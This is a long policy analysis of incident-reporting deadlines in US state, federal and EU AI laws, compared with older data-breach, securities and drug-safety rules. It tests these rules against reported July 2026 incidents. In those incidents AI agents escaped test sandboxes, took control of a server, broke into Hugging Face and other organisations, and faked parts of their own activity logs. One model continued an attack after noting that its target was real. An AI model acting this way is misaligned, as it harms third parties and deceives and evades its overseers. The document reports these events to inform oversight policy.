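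A reporting clock that starts when someone learns of an incident does not limit how long the incident goes unnoticed. In the example, the engineer discovers the theft 11 days after it happens. Cutting the reporting limit from 72 hours to 24 would bring the report forward by two days, while monitoring good enough to catch the theft as it happened would bring it forward by 11. Legislators who want faster reports should therefore also consider what the safety framework requires on detection.

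### The limits in AI laws and bills

| Measure | Ordinary limit | Starts when the developer | Urgent limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | 15 days | Discovers the incident | 24 hours from discovering an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury |
| New York RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | 72 hours | Learns of the incident, or of facts sufficient for a reasonable belief in it | No separate limit |
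| Illinois SB 315, reports from 1 January 2028 | 72 hours | Starting point absent from the National Law Review's guide | 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious bodily injury |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 text | 72 hours | Learns facts sufficient for a reasonable belief | 24 hours from discovering an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | 7 days | Knows or reasonably believes that reportable activity has occurred | No separate limit |
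| EU Code of Practice | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, by type of incident | Becomes aware that its model was involved | The 2-day limit covers disruption of critical infrastructure |

The starting point of California's 15-day limit is easy to misstate. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis written for legislators before the final votes, describes the limit in its synopsis as 15 days "of the incident", but its detailed account of the bill gives 15 days from discovery of the incident. The statute does not define discovery. In the example, a developer could date it to the traffic alert, the engineer's logs or the committee's conclusion, so the deadline could be as early as 23 February or as late as 13 March. Utah's HB 286 would also have given large developers 15 days, as Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reported,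 but the bill died in the state Senate.

New York's deadline has also been described in two ways. The legislature's 2025 text would start the 72 hours once the developer has enough facts to reasonably believe an incident has occurred. When Governor Hochul signed the act that December, her office described the limit as 72 hours from "determining that an incident occurred". In the example, using the later starting point moves the deadline from 15 February to 1 March. Amendments signed in March 2026 revised the act again before it takes effect the following January, and developers will have to take the starting point from the amended wording.

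A National Law Review guide for businesses lists Illinois's 72-hour and 24-hour limits and advises companies to align their incident plans with them, but does not mention what starts either clock. It also describes the FRONTIER Act as requiring "24-hour critical incident reporting", although the 24-hour limit applies only to incidents that put lives at imminent risk.

The June 2026 draft of the FRONTIER Act gave developers 15 days from discovery to report. The July bill shortened that deadline and tightened the definition of when it starts. Its starting point is the best of the American ones because it depends on facts rather than on a conclusion. The wording is almost the same as in a 2022 law on cyberattacks against critical infrastructure. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which administers that law, said in its proposed rule that forming a reasonable belief should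 take hours rather than days, and that technical staff would normally do it without waiting for executives. If the Commerce Department read the AI bill the same way, a developer could not delay a report until its board had met.

The bill's 24-hour limit for urgent reports is less well drafted. It starts when a developer "discovers" an incident that endangers life, while the 72-hour limit for ordinary reports starts when the developer has enough facts for a reasonable belief. Suppose a developer has enough evidence on Monday at 9 a.m. to believe that it has lost control of a model, and confirms on Wednesday at 3 p.m. that people are in danger. The ordinary report to the Under Secretary is due on Thursday at 9 a.m. If discovery means confirmation, the urgent report to the police is due six hours after the ordinary one. Congress could fix this, perhaps through Trahan's revision, by starting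 both clocks at reasonable belief.

Representative Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act would also give the government a deadline. According to the Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*, Commerce would have 48 hours to notify congressional leaders and the relevant committee chairs of the most serious incidents, such as evidence that a model can improve itself. Before that, the developer would have seven days to report. The bill applies the same seven-day limit to a doubtful capability test, which a developer might reasonably take a week to repeat, and to a theft in progress, for which a week is too long.

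The EU's Code of Practice varies the reporting deadline by type of incident. Signatories have two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach such as stolen weights, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights. Allowing twice as long for a death as for a theft makes sense if the deadlines reflect how much an authority can still prevent, since a failing power grid or a recent theft gets worse quickly. Causation also takes longer to establish for a death. The clock starts only when the developer learns that its model was involved, which may be weeks after it learns of the death.

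### How long evaluators have

Under the July FRONTIER text, a licensed evaluator (IVO) must report to the government at least every six months. It must also file a supplemental report within seven days of determining that an earlier favourable finding no longer holds. If it determines that a model falls short of acceptable risk mitigation in a way that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce as soon as practicable and within 72 hours.

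The supplemental report starts a series of further deadlines. If everyone uses all the time allowed and the evaluator makes its determination on Monday 1 March 2027, the calendar looks like this:

| Day | Date | Step | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 March | Evaluator determines that its earlier finding no longer holds | Nobody yet |
| 3 | 4 March | Referral, only if the evaluator also finds an imminent catastrophic risk | Secretary of Commerce |
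| 7 | 8 March | Supplemental report | Under Secretary and developer, at the same time |
| 14 | 15 March | Developer's account of the corrective actions it has taken or plans | Evaluator |
| 21 | 22 March | Evaluator's signed opinion on whether those actions are adequate | Developer |
| 28 | 29 March | Developer's response, with the evaluator's opinion | Under Secretary |

By day 7 the government has most of what it needs to judge the danger. The supplemental report must describe the information that changed the evaluator's mind, assess whether the problem poses an imminent catastrophic risk, and list the corrective actions needed. Because the evaluator sends the report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, the developer can't negotiate the text before the government sees it.

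For the next three weeks, officials may not know what the developer is doing about it. The developer's response is due by day 14 and the evaluator's opinion by day 21, but under the bill each goes only to the other party. In the meantime, the Under Secretary may ask for supporting materials or order an extra assessment, though it is unclear from the bill whether supporting materials include the developer's response. Sending the Under Secretary copies of both documents would close most of this information gap without any extra writing. The timetable does not require the developer to stop using the model, so a pause would need the developer's agreement or an emergency order.

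This cycle is only a little faster than the routine one. After an ordinary assessment report, the developer has 14 days to respond to the evaluator, the evaluator has 7 days to give its opinion, and the developer must make its submission to the government within 30 days of receiving the report. After a supplemental report, which follows a finding that a model is no longer acceptably safe, the submission is due after 21 days, nine days sooner.

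Both evaluator deadlines also start from a determination, and the bill sets no limit on how long an evaluator may take to reach one. An evaluator that sees a worrying result on 1 March can therefore keep testing until April without being late. The bill is stricter with developers, whom it judges by the facts they have learned. Some freedom for evaluators is useful, since a mistaken alarm could take a valuable model out of service. But there is little reason to give an evaluator the more lenient test, because it has more expertise than the developer and less to lose from an early warning.

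Anthropic's draft bill would start the clock later still. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, which relays Politico's account of the text, evaluators that find an imminent risk would have 72 hours from completing their assessment to report it to Commerce. If an assessment runs from 1 March to 9 April and the evaluator becomes convinced of an imminent danger on 10 March, the referral is due by 13 March under the July FRONTIER text and by 12 April under Anthropic's draft, as reported. The evaluator could warn the government earlier, or perhaps complete that part of its assessment early, but the deadline would not require either.

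The July text sets no emergency reporting deadline for compliance auditors. They give their report to the developer, which then has 30 days to publish a summary and send the government a redacted copy. An auditor who found signs of an imminent catastrophe during an audit would have no duty under the bill to tell the government.

### Data breaches, network attacks and investors

Older computer security rules have used most of these starting points. Under Article 33 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, the organisation responsible for personal data must notify the national regulator of a breach without undue delay and, where feasible, within 72 hours of becoming aware of it. It need not do so if the breach is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk. If it reports late it must explain why, and it may supply information in phases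 if it does not have everything at once. It must also record every breach, including those it does not report, so that the regulator can check its decisions. The FRONTIER Act's July text does not require developers to log incidents they looked at and decided not to report.

European regulators interpret "aware" as having a reasonable degree of certainty that a security incident has compromised personal data. They allow a short investigation first but expect it to begin promptly. A dispute with Twitter concerned how much delay a company's internal procedures could excuse. A contractor received a report on 26 December 2018 of a bug that made some users' protected tweets public. Lawyers at Twitter's American parent company concluded on 3 January that the company should treat it as an incident. Staff then left the data protection officer off the internal ticket, and the officer learned of the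 bug on 7 January. Twitter's Irish subsidiary, which was legally responsible for European users' data, notified the Irish regulator the next day.

The subsidiary argued that its 72 hours began on 7 January. The regulator ruled that the subsidiary should have known by 3 January at the latest, which put the deadline on 6 January. A frontier developer could make the same argument under the July FRONTIER text, because the bill does not specify whose knowledge counts as the developer's. A rule like the EPA's for chemical companies, which counts what a capable employee knows as the company's knowledge, would settle the question.

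The EU's NIS2 directive, which member states had to put into national law by October 2024, covers significant incidents at organisations such as energy companies, hospitals and cloud providers. It splits the report into stages:

| Stage under NIS2 | Time allowed | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning | 24 hours from becoming aware | Whether the organisation suspects a malicious cause, and whether other countries could be affected |
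| Incident notification | 72 hours from becoming aware | First assessment of severity and impact, with technical signs of the intrusion where available |
| Intermediate report | On request | Updates on the situation |
| Final report | One month after the notification | Detailed description, likely cause, countermeasures and any cross-border effects |

If the incident is still going on after a month, the organisation files a progress report and then a final report within a month of dealing with it. The authority should answer the early warning within 24 hours where possible, and include advice if the organisation asks for it. If these rules applied to the stolen weights, and the organisation became aware of the theft on 12 February, the early warning would be due on 13 February, the notification on 15 February and the final report by 15 March.

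Since December 2023, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has required listed companies to disclose a cybersecurity incident publicly within four business days of determining that it is material. An incident is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. The company must describe the incident's nature, scope, timing and likely impact, and must amend the filing if it later learns details that were missing. The US Attorney General can delay publication for reasons of national security or public safety.

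The SEC saw this weakness and required companies to decide on materiality "without unreasonable delay" after discovery. Its explanation of the rule gives examples of unreasonable delay, such as postponing a board committee's meeting past the time normally needed to convene it. The rule still gives companies considerable leeway. In the example, a company that reached its conclusion on 26 February would have until 4 March to report, 20 days after the engineer found the logs.

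Starting the clock at a company's determination makes some sense when the disclosure is for investors, because a public filing moves share prices and a false alarm costs shareholders money that a correction may not restore. A confidential report to a safety agency has no such effect, so there is less reason to let an AI developer finish deliberating before it tells the government. The case for waiting is stronger if the agency might order a shutdown based on the first report.

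### How companies behave under a deadline

American drug companies provide the largest body of evidence on a 15-day limit, which California also uses. They must report serious and unexpected side effects to the Food and Drug Administration within 15 calendar days of first receiving the information. Paul Ma, Iván Marinovic and Pinar Karaca-Mandic examined about 1.6 million such reports from 2004 to 2014 and found that companies sent about 10 per cent of them late. Some 40,000 of the late reports concerned patient deaths, and reports of deaths were more likely to be late than other reports. The data cannot show whether companies needed longer to check these cases or were reluctant to report them. Either explanation is worrying for a frontier AI law, because it would mean that the most harmful incidents are the most likely to be reported late.

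That study covers an industry with decades of practice, a standard form and large departments that work mainly on reporting. AI developers will have few incidents to practise on, so their punctuality rate will probably be lower than 90 per cent.

Data-breach figures suggest that companies without a firm deadline wait weeks to report. The security company Redscan obtained about 180 breach reports that British organisations sent to the data protection regulator in the year before GDPR took effect, when most organisations had no fixed limit. On average, they reported 21 days after discovering the breach. More than 90 per cent of the reports left out the breach's impact or described it as unknown. The wait evidently did not produce complete reports, which weakens the argument that companies given more time will use it to get the facts right.

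GDPR's firm 72-hour deadline also caused problems. In September 2018, a few months after the law took effect, a deputy head of the British regulator said its breach line was receiving about 500 calls a week. Roughly a third came from organisations that decided, after talking to the regulator's staff, that they had nothing to report. He also complained of incomplete reports and of companies that counted the 72 hours as working hours. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the deadline to 96 hours and requiring reports only for breaches likely to cause a high risk. Unnecessary calls would be a much smaller burden for a frontier AI office, because it would not hear from every kind of business.

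Australian privacy law gives an organisation that suspects a serious data breach 30 days to assess it, and requires notice as soon as practicable once there are reasonable grounds to believe that one occurred. In the regulator's half-yearly figures for 2021 and 2022, roughly 70 to 75 per cent of organisations notified it within 30 days of becoming aware of the incident. An assessment limit puts some pressure on organisations to investigate quickly, but 30 days is far too long to assess a suspected theft of model weights.

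Early filings under the SEC's rule were usually prompt but often incomplete. The law firm Paul Hastings reviewed 75 filings by 48 companies from roughly the rule's first year and found that companies made 78 per cent of them within eight days of discovering the incident. Fewer than one in ten filings described the material impact, and 42 per cent of the companies filed more than once on the same incident. Many early filers had not yet decided whether the incident was material, and in May 2024 an SEC official asked such companies to use a different heading on the form.

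The sample contains only incidents that companies disclosed, so this is weak evidence that companies make their determinations promptly. A company that spent six months failing to decide, or decided that a serious breach was immaterial, would not appear in it. Research from before the rule suggests that companies withheld the more serious attacks. Eli Amir, Shai Levi and Tsafrir Livne compared cyberattacks that American companies had disclosed with attacks that companies had withheld and outsiders later uncovered. Share prices fell by about 0.7 per cent in the month of discovery for the disclosed attacks and by about 3.6 per cent for the withheld ones.

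### A short notice first, a full report later

Speed and accuracy conflict because a company knows least in the first hours after an incident. If the only report is due within 24 hours, it will include guesses, and staff who should be containing the problem will be writing to a regulator. A single deadline of 15 days allows a more accurate report, but the government loses two weeks in which it could have warned other laboratories. Staged reporting avoids this choice by letting the developer first send a few lines saying that something has probably happened, then send the details once it has them.

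American nuclear power plants have long reported events in stages. Operators notify the Nuclear Regulatory Commission within one, four or eight hours, depending on the event, and for many events they also file a written report within 60 days. They can retract the first notice if analysis shows that the event was not reportable. An engineer who knows that a mistaken notice can be withdrawn has less reason to wait for certainty before reporting.

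Frontier AI laws contain parts of this system. The EU Code is the most complete, with an initial report, updates at least every four weeks while the incident is unresolved, and a final report within 60 days after it is resolved. Moran's bill would require supplements as information becomes available, according to the Gladewater Mirror. California lets developers file an amended report but does not require it.

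The July text from the U.S. House of Representatives is closer to a staged system than it looks. Its 72-hour report must give only the date of the incident, the reason it qualifies, whether it involved internal use of a model, and other basic information, plus anything the Under Secretary adds by regulation. A developer can write that in an afternoon. But the bill doesn't require a second report. It lets developers amend the first one "as necessary" and sets no date for doing so, so a developer could meet the deadline with a four-sentence description of a theft and never add to it. The Under Secretary might fill this gap by requiring additional information, but setting a date for a final report in the statute would be safer.

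One objection to staged reporting is that it adds paperwork. A theft at a developer covered by California, New York, Illinois, federal and EU rules could require fifteen reports, three to each of five authorities. Shared forms would remove most of that burden. It is harder to stop officials from treating a first notice as a definitive account. If an agency responds to a tentative warning by demanding a shutdown, developers will learn to send their first notice late or have lawyers remove most of the detail. NIS2 partly addresses this by stating that notification alone does not increase an organisation's liability.

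Staged reporting suits capability findings particularly well, because repeating a test makes its result more reliable. A developer whose model unexpectedly doubles novices' success at a weapons-related task could send the score and the number of participants within three days, repeat the test, and report the combined result two weeks later. The developer could file the first report before deciding whether the model was dangerous, and the three-day deadline would prevent it from delaying that report until a retest produced a lower score.

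A staged system still needs its clock to start at the right time. If the 24 hours for an early warning ran from a formal determination, the warning in the theft example would arrive on 27 February, 15 days after the engineer found the logs. Starting from reasonable belief would remove that delay, but a developer could still avoid learning the facts by leaving a traffic alert uninvestigated. A second limit would address this by requiring a notice within, say, ten days of any suspicion that the developer has not ruled out. In the example, that notice would be due by 18 February, even if nobody opened the logs until March.

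## Testing the reporting rules on the July 2026 incidents

In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' computers during cybersecurity tests. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, and Anthropic's models gained access to the systems of three organisations. Both companies published dated accounts, which can be checked against six sets of reporting rules. Only two of the six, California's SB 53 and the EU's rules, were in force at the time.

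### What OpenAI knew and when

The intrusion into Hugging Face took place between 11 and 13 July, but OpenAI's staff had seen signs of trouble more than six weeks earlier. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published on 26 August, reports that in late May an internal team saw an agent (a model working through a task on its own) using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission.

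A technical report that OpenAI released the same day describes the next few weeks. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity inside the research network. Responders traced it to a hacking evaluation called ExploitGym, in which agents were using a shared software server to exchange messages and reach other machines. The on-call staff advised that the run could continue. On 5 July, after the server had failed, responders found that someone had taken administrator-level control of it. OpenAI took the server offline that day and resumed its cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet by 8 July.

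Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. It announced the breach on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, and had already gone to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The next day OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI's monitoring raised another alert on 19 July. On 20 July staff connected the alert with the breach and told Hugging Face, and OpenAI (2026) disclosed the connection publicly on 21 July. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that an OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg the company had communicated with law enforcement and other authorities, without naming them or giving a date.

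The published record does not show who inside OpenAI knew what. The company says that on 5 July the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board or understand its significance, but its responders had identified a message board on 27 June. OpenAI has not released the internal messages that would show where the information stopped being passed on. The outside investigators from METR and Redwood Research could not answer this question because, Mission Local reported, they had agreed not to examine how well the company responded. Their review also began with events on 26 June, a month after the first warning.

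### What Anthropic knew and when

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search the records of 141,006 of its own evaluation runs. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the review began on 23 July, and the company stopped all its cyber evaluations that day after finding signs of internet access. By 24 July it had identified three incidents, involving six runs. On 27 July it sent notices to the three organisations and to Irregular, the testing partner whose environment the models had used. When it published its statement on 30 July, it had reached two of the organisations, and neither had noticed anything. The statement does not mention a report to any public authority.

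The earliest incidents dated from April, so Anthropic had evidence for about three months without recognising it. Anthropic's follow-up, *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), explains that the company generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of evaluation transcripts after the fact. Anthropic has not disclosed whether that sample included any of the six runs. If a reviewer had flagged one in the spring, the company's knowledge would date from then, but there is no public evidence of this. An independent review was still only planned at the end of August.

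### The result under each rule

The table uses two starting dates for OpenAI: 5 July, when the company found that its internal server had been compromised, and 20 July, when it connected its models with Hugging Face. Anthropic's starting date is 24 July. The table counts 72 hours as three calendar days, and gives due dates even where a rule probably did not cover the event, so that the deadlines can be compared. Neither company reported an imminent danger to life, so the 24-hour limits for emergencies would not have applied.

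| Rule | Status in July 2026 | Recipient | OpenAI: reportable? | Due from 5 July | Due from 20 July | Anthropic: reportable? | Due from 24 July |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force | Office of Emergency Services | No, according to the state; arguable | 20 July | 4 August | Probably not | 8 August |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Hypothetical; takes effect 1 January 2027 | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Probably not | 8 July | 23 July | Probably not | 27 July |
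| Illinois SB 315 | Hypothetical; signed 6 July, not yet in effect | State emergency management agency and attorney general | Probably not | 8 July, if knowledge starts the clock | 23 July, on the same assumption | Probably not | 27 July, on the same assumption |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Hypothetical; bill | Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security | Probably, as loss of control | 8 July | 23 July | Doubtful | 27 July |
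| AI Incident Reporting Act | Hypothetical; bill | Commerce Department | Yes, if Commerce had designated the models | 12 July | 27 July | Probably, on the same condition | 31 July |
| EU Code of Practice | In force for signatories | EU AI Office | Probably, as a serious cybersecurity breach | 10 July, if the server breach was serious enough | 25 July | Probably | 29 July |

Lawyers disagree about when the Illinois act takes effect. Wilson Sonsini says most of its provisions start on 1 January 2027, while the National Law Review's guide gives 2028 as the start of incident reporting. Both dates fall after July 2026, so the disagreement doesn't change the result for that month's incidents.

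### Why the state laws probably did not apply

The intrusions caused no injury or catastrophic harm, so only the deception clause in California's definition could apply. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, tested OpenAI's incident against that clause soon after the disclosure. They thought the agents might have deceived OpenAI, but it was not yet known whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. They thought the clause's exclusion for tests would not rule the incident out, because ExploitGym measures hacking ability and, as far as they knew, was not designed to provoke an attack on a real company. The hardest element to meet was a "materially increased catastrophic risk", since the financial harm was limited and nobody was hurt.

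Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. OpenAI's technical report and the METR investigation came out 16 days later. Investigators found that agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, according to Mission Local, which is fairly direct evidence of deception. In the same week, OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and wrote that its models were reaching a level of capability that could allow a real loss of control. The question was closer than Snow's answer suggests, but his answer is still defensible, because stealing test answers is far less serious than killing fifty people or causing a billion dollars of damage.

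SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), excludes evaluations only from its deception clause, and only when they are designed to elicit deception. KQED described the exclusion too broadly when it reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. If OpenAI had lost control of a model during an evaluation and someone had died, the company would have had to report it.

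New York and Illinois adopted the same definition, so their laws would probably have produced the same result. The New York State Senate's text of the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* also limits the law to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state. OpenAI's released model GPT-5.6 Sol would qualify if customers there use it, but an unreleased research model did most of the damage in the intrusion, and OpenAI has not disclosed whether anyone developed or ran that model in New York.

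The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 would have fitted the facts better, because it defined a reportable incident by evidence of an increased risk of critical harm rather than by injury. OpenAI could hardly call the incident a warning shot and deny that it was evidence of such a risk. If New York had not copied California's definition, it would probably have received a report.

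### How the other rules treat the tests

The July FRONTIER text from the U.S. House of Representatives is dated 22 July, the day after OpenAI's disclosure. Its loss-of-control clause covers any loss of control, with or without an injury, and does not exclude tests. OpenAI's agents got around its network restrictions and attacked another company for days before OpenAI noticed, which would count as loss of control in the ordinary sense. The events of 5 July are less clear, because OpenAI shut the server down on the day of the alert and could argue that it never lost control.

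Anthropic would have a stronger defence under the FRONTIER Act. It argued that the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, because its models did what the test asked. According to Anthropic, a configuration mistake had left the test environment open to the internet, and the prompt had wrongly told the models they had no internet access. However, in all four runs involving Opus 4.7, the model identified the target as real in its written reasoning and continued the attack. The bill does not define loss of control, so whether this was one depends on whether a developer has control whenever a model follows its instructions, or only when the developer also knows where the model is acting.

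The AI Incident Reporting Act avoids most of this difficulty because it covers attempts to gain unauthorised access. Its exclusion for tests would not cover GPT-5.6 Sol, because it applies only to models that are not in production use. OpenAI would have a stronger argument for excluding the research model. It found afterwards that adding the instructions and software it uses in ChatGPT could make a model more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure in the same evaluation. This supports the claim that the behaviour did not predict what would happen in deployment. But the exclusion also requires that the behaviour was caused only by a test designed to elicit it, and OpenAI had designed ExploitGym to stay inside its own network.

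Both companies have signed the EU's Code of Practice, and the Hugging Face intrusion fits its category of serious cybersecurity breaches better than it fits any American definition in force. The main doubt is whether the EU's rules apply to a model that a company never puts on the market. Even if they don't, OpenAI may have had to report, since GPT-5.6 Sol agents also ran commands on a Hugging Face server and copied private data from the platform. The European Commission could not fine model developers until 2 August 2026, so a signatory that did not report in July risked little.

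### When belief became reasonable

OpenAI's deadline depends on which event it had to report. The company knew of the attack on Hugging Face once Hugging Face announced it on 16 July, but nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that anyone at the company connected the attack with its own models before 20 July. If the event was instead a loss of control inside OpenAI's own network, the company had substantial evidence of it by 5 July. A 72-hour limit from that date would have expired on 8 July, three days before agents first broke into Hugging Face. A seven-day limit would have expired on 12 July, in the middle of the intrusion, and a 15-day limit on 20 July, a week after it ended.

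The reporting period could start even earlier if the law counts what ordinary staff know. The responders who traced the network activity on 27 June arguably had enough evidence for a reasonable belief, which would make a 72-hour report due on 30 June. The team that saw unauthorised internet access in late May had weaker evidence of the same problem. None of the American texts specifies whose knowledge counts, so OpenAI could argue that the period started when its leaders understood what had happened.

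New York's amended wording is also unclear about when the deadline starts. It gives a developer 72 hours from determining that an incident has occurred "or" from learning facts that support a reasonable belief that one has, without specifying which date governs when the two differ. A cautious developer would use the earlier date, but a developer could argue that the wording allows the later one.

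An early report might not have prevented the intrusion. On 5 July OpenAI's responders knew more than an official would have learned from a short first notice, and the company still restarted its evaluations two days later. Better monitoring would probably have helped more. OpenAI estimates that its current system for checking models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. The company had been using such monitors elsewhere, but not on these evaluations.

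For Anthropic, the choice of starting point changes the deadline by only a day. On 23 July it had transcripts suggesting internet access, and on 24 July it had confirmed all three incidents. None of the deadlines would have made it search its records sooner. It searched them because of OpenAI's public disclosure, and found the incidents within three days of it. A confidential report from OpenAI to a state office would not have prompted the search unless officials had passed on a warning.

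### Official inquiries

No SB 53 report about either incident has become public, and the law exempts such reports from public records requests. The state also accepts confidential summaries of risks from internal use, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, and either company may have described its incidents in those summaries. At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. Mission Local reported that members of Congress demanded records from OpenAI, with little result. OpenAI has since asked California to strengthen the law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

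California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation and sued OpenAI on 16 November. He alleges that its failure to secure and monitor its tests created a public nuisance and broke the state's Unfair Competition Law, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reported that his office called the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment. OpenAI responded that the suit singles it out over a problem every major laboratory has identified.

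California is suing over an event that its own emergency office considered too minor to report under the state's AI law. The two claims rely on general business and nuisance law, and neither is for a missed incident report. Bonta also described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 known incidents. The lawsuit may reveal more about these incidents than SB 53 has, because a court can order OpenAI to hand over its internal records, including those from late May and 27 June.

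## Deciding who receives reports and what follows

An incident report is of little use unless the office that receives it can assess it and act on it, or pass it to someone who can. Legislators have chosen different kinds of offices. In California, reports go to an emergency agency that mostly deals with wildfires, earthquakes and floods. In New York they go to a financial regulator, in Illinois to both an emergency agency and the attorney general, and in the EU to the AI Office. The FRONTIER Act and Representative Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act would send reports to the Commerce Department, while the AI Kill Switch Act would send them to the Department of Homeland Security, as Broadband Breakfast reported.

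### Strengths and weaknesses of each recipient

An emergency agency can reach hospitals, utilities and police at any hour, but until now it has had little reason to employ people who can tell whether a model has deceived its developer. New York's financial regulator has required banks and insurers to report cyberattacks within 72 hours since 2017, so it at least has staff who are used to reading such reports. Commerce has more relevant expertise because its CAISI already tests frontier models.

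The July FRONTIER text would send reports to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security rather than to CAISI. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a LessWrong post, criticises the bill for creating this office in a single line of its definitions and then relying on it to carry out most of the law. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write rules on safety frameworks and evaluators and open two confidential reporting channels. The bill's only fee covers the cost of registering large developers. The bill requires the Under Secretary to review every report a developer files, but unless Congress appropriates more money, the office will have few people to read them.

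An attorney general can take a company to court, which makes the office a powerful recipient but also gives the company's lawyers a reason to remove detail from the report. The July bill creates this problem by letting state attorneys general opt in to receive incident reports. American aviation regulators had a similar problem in 1975, when they set up a voluntary scheme for pilots to report mistakes and many pilots didn't trust it. NASA, which cannot punish pilots, took over collecting the reports the next year and removes names before sharing them. A developer with a legal duty to report must do so no matter who receives the report, but it can still choose how much to explain.

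Under Moran's bill, Congress would learn of the gravest cases within 48 hours of Commerce learning of them. That would stop an administration from withholding news of an incident to keep a model in use. But Congress can't halt a model quickly, and each extra reader makes a leak more likely. The July FRONTIER text would give Congress much less information. From 2028, the Under Secretary would send Congress a yearly report with anonymised totals. Congress would otherwise hear about a dangerous model only if the Commerce Secretary issued an emergency order.

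Other developers may need a warning most, since Anthropic found its own July incidents only after OpenAI announced the Hugging Face intrusion. None of the American texts clearly requires the government to pass a warning on. The July bill limits access to reports to personnel with a "specific need to know", which a cautious official might take as a reason not to share even a summary with the names removed.

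The White House already has a precedent for this kind of sharing in Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for cybersecurity problems that AI discovers, which it announced in July (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Companies can also share information about cyber threats with each other under a 2015 law that protects them from antitrust claims. The June draft would have extended that law to 2035, Roll Call reported, but the July bill omits the extension. It is unclear whether a warning that a model deceives its monitors would count as a cyber threat.

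### California's first year

Only California has any experience receiving these reports, and almost nothing about that experience is public. SB 53 requires the Office of Emergency Services to publish anonymised, aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, an entry in the state's register of agency reports, gives 1 January 2027 as the first due date. The best evidence so far is the office's August testimony that the Hugging Face intrusion did not meet the threshold.

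The office can do little with a report except pass it on. The version of the code that Counsel Stack reproduces lets the office and the state attorney general send reports to the Governor, the Legislature, the federal government or other state agencies, but they must first "strongly consider" any risk to trade secrets, public safety, cybersecurity or national security. SB 53 does not let the office pause a model, order a repair or send in an evaluator. If a developer reported that it had lost control of a model, the office could alert others and plan for the damage.

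January's report may not reveal much either. There are so few frontier developers that if the office received one report of a lost model, readers could probably guess whose it was. Officials will be tempted to describe the incident too generally for anyone to learn from it. A total of zero would be informative, though, because it would mean that the law didn't require anyone to report an incident in a year when models broke into several companies.

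In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out SB 53, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) list the sorting of incident reports by urgency among the choices California has yet to settle. They write that the state will need to ensure that government receives enough information on serious incidents. One of the report's writers has since joined the Office of Emergency Services.

### Redactions and public access

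The confidentiality rules in the July text from the U.S. House of Representatives depend on who wrote the document. When a licensed evaluator (IVO) delivers its regular assessment of a very large developer, the Under Secretary and the developer both get the full version that day.

The developer then has 30 days, until 31 March, to publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the assessment. It may remove only what is reasonably necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, its risk-prevention mechanisms, public safety, national security or personal privacy. In the published copy, it must describe the kind of material removed and justify each omission.

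The Under Secretary, the US Attorney General or a state attorney general who has opted in can ask for a review if they think the developer removed too much. The Under Secretary then has 30 days to decide and may read the full assessment in private. For a request made on 31 March, the decision would be due by 30 April, two months after the evaluator delivered its findings. The bill sets no deadline for a developer that loses to restore the text. Journalists and independent researchers, the people most likely to notice an evasive redaction, cannot ask for a review.

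Developers have more freedom to redact their own documents, such as transparency reports. They can redact for similar reasons, but without the "reasonably necessary" limit or any review. They must still justify each redaction and keep the removed text for five years. The bill is inconsistent on compliance audits. The general rule on redactions would give the Under Secretary the full text of any published document, but the audit provisions give officials only a redacted report, even on request.

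The duty to publish covers an evaluator's regular assessments but not the supplemental report it files when it decides that a model is no longer acceptably safe. The public might not learn of that decision until the next regular assessment, which could be almost six months later.

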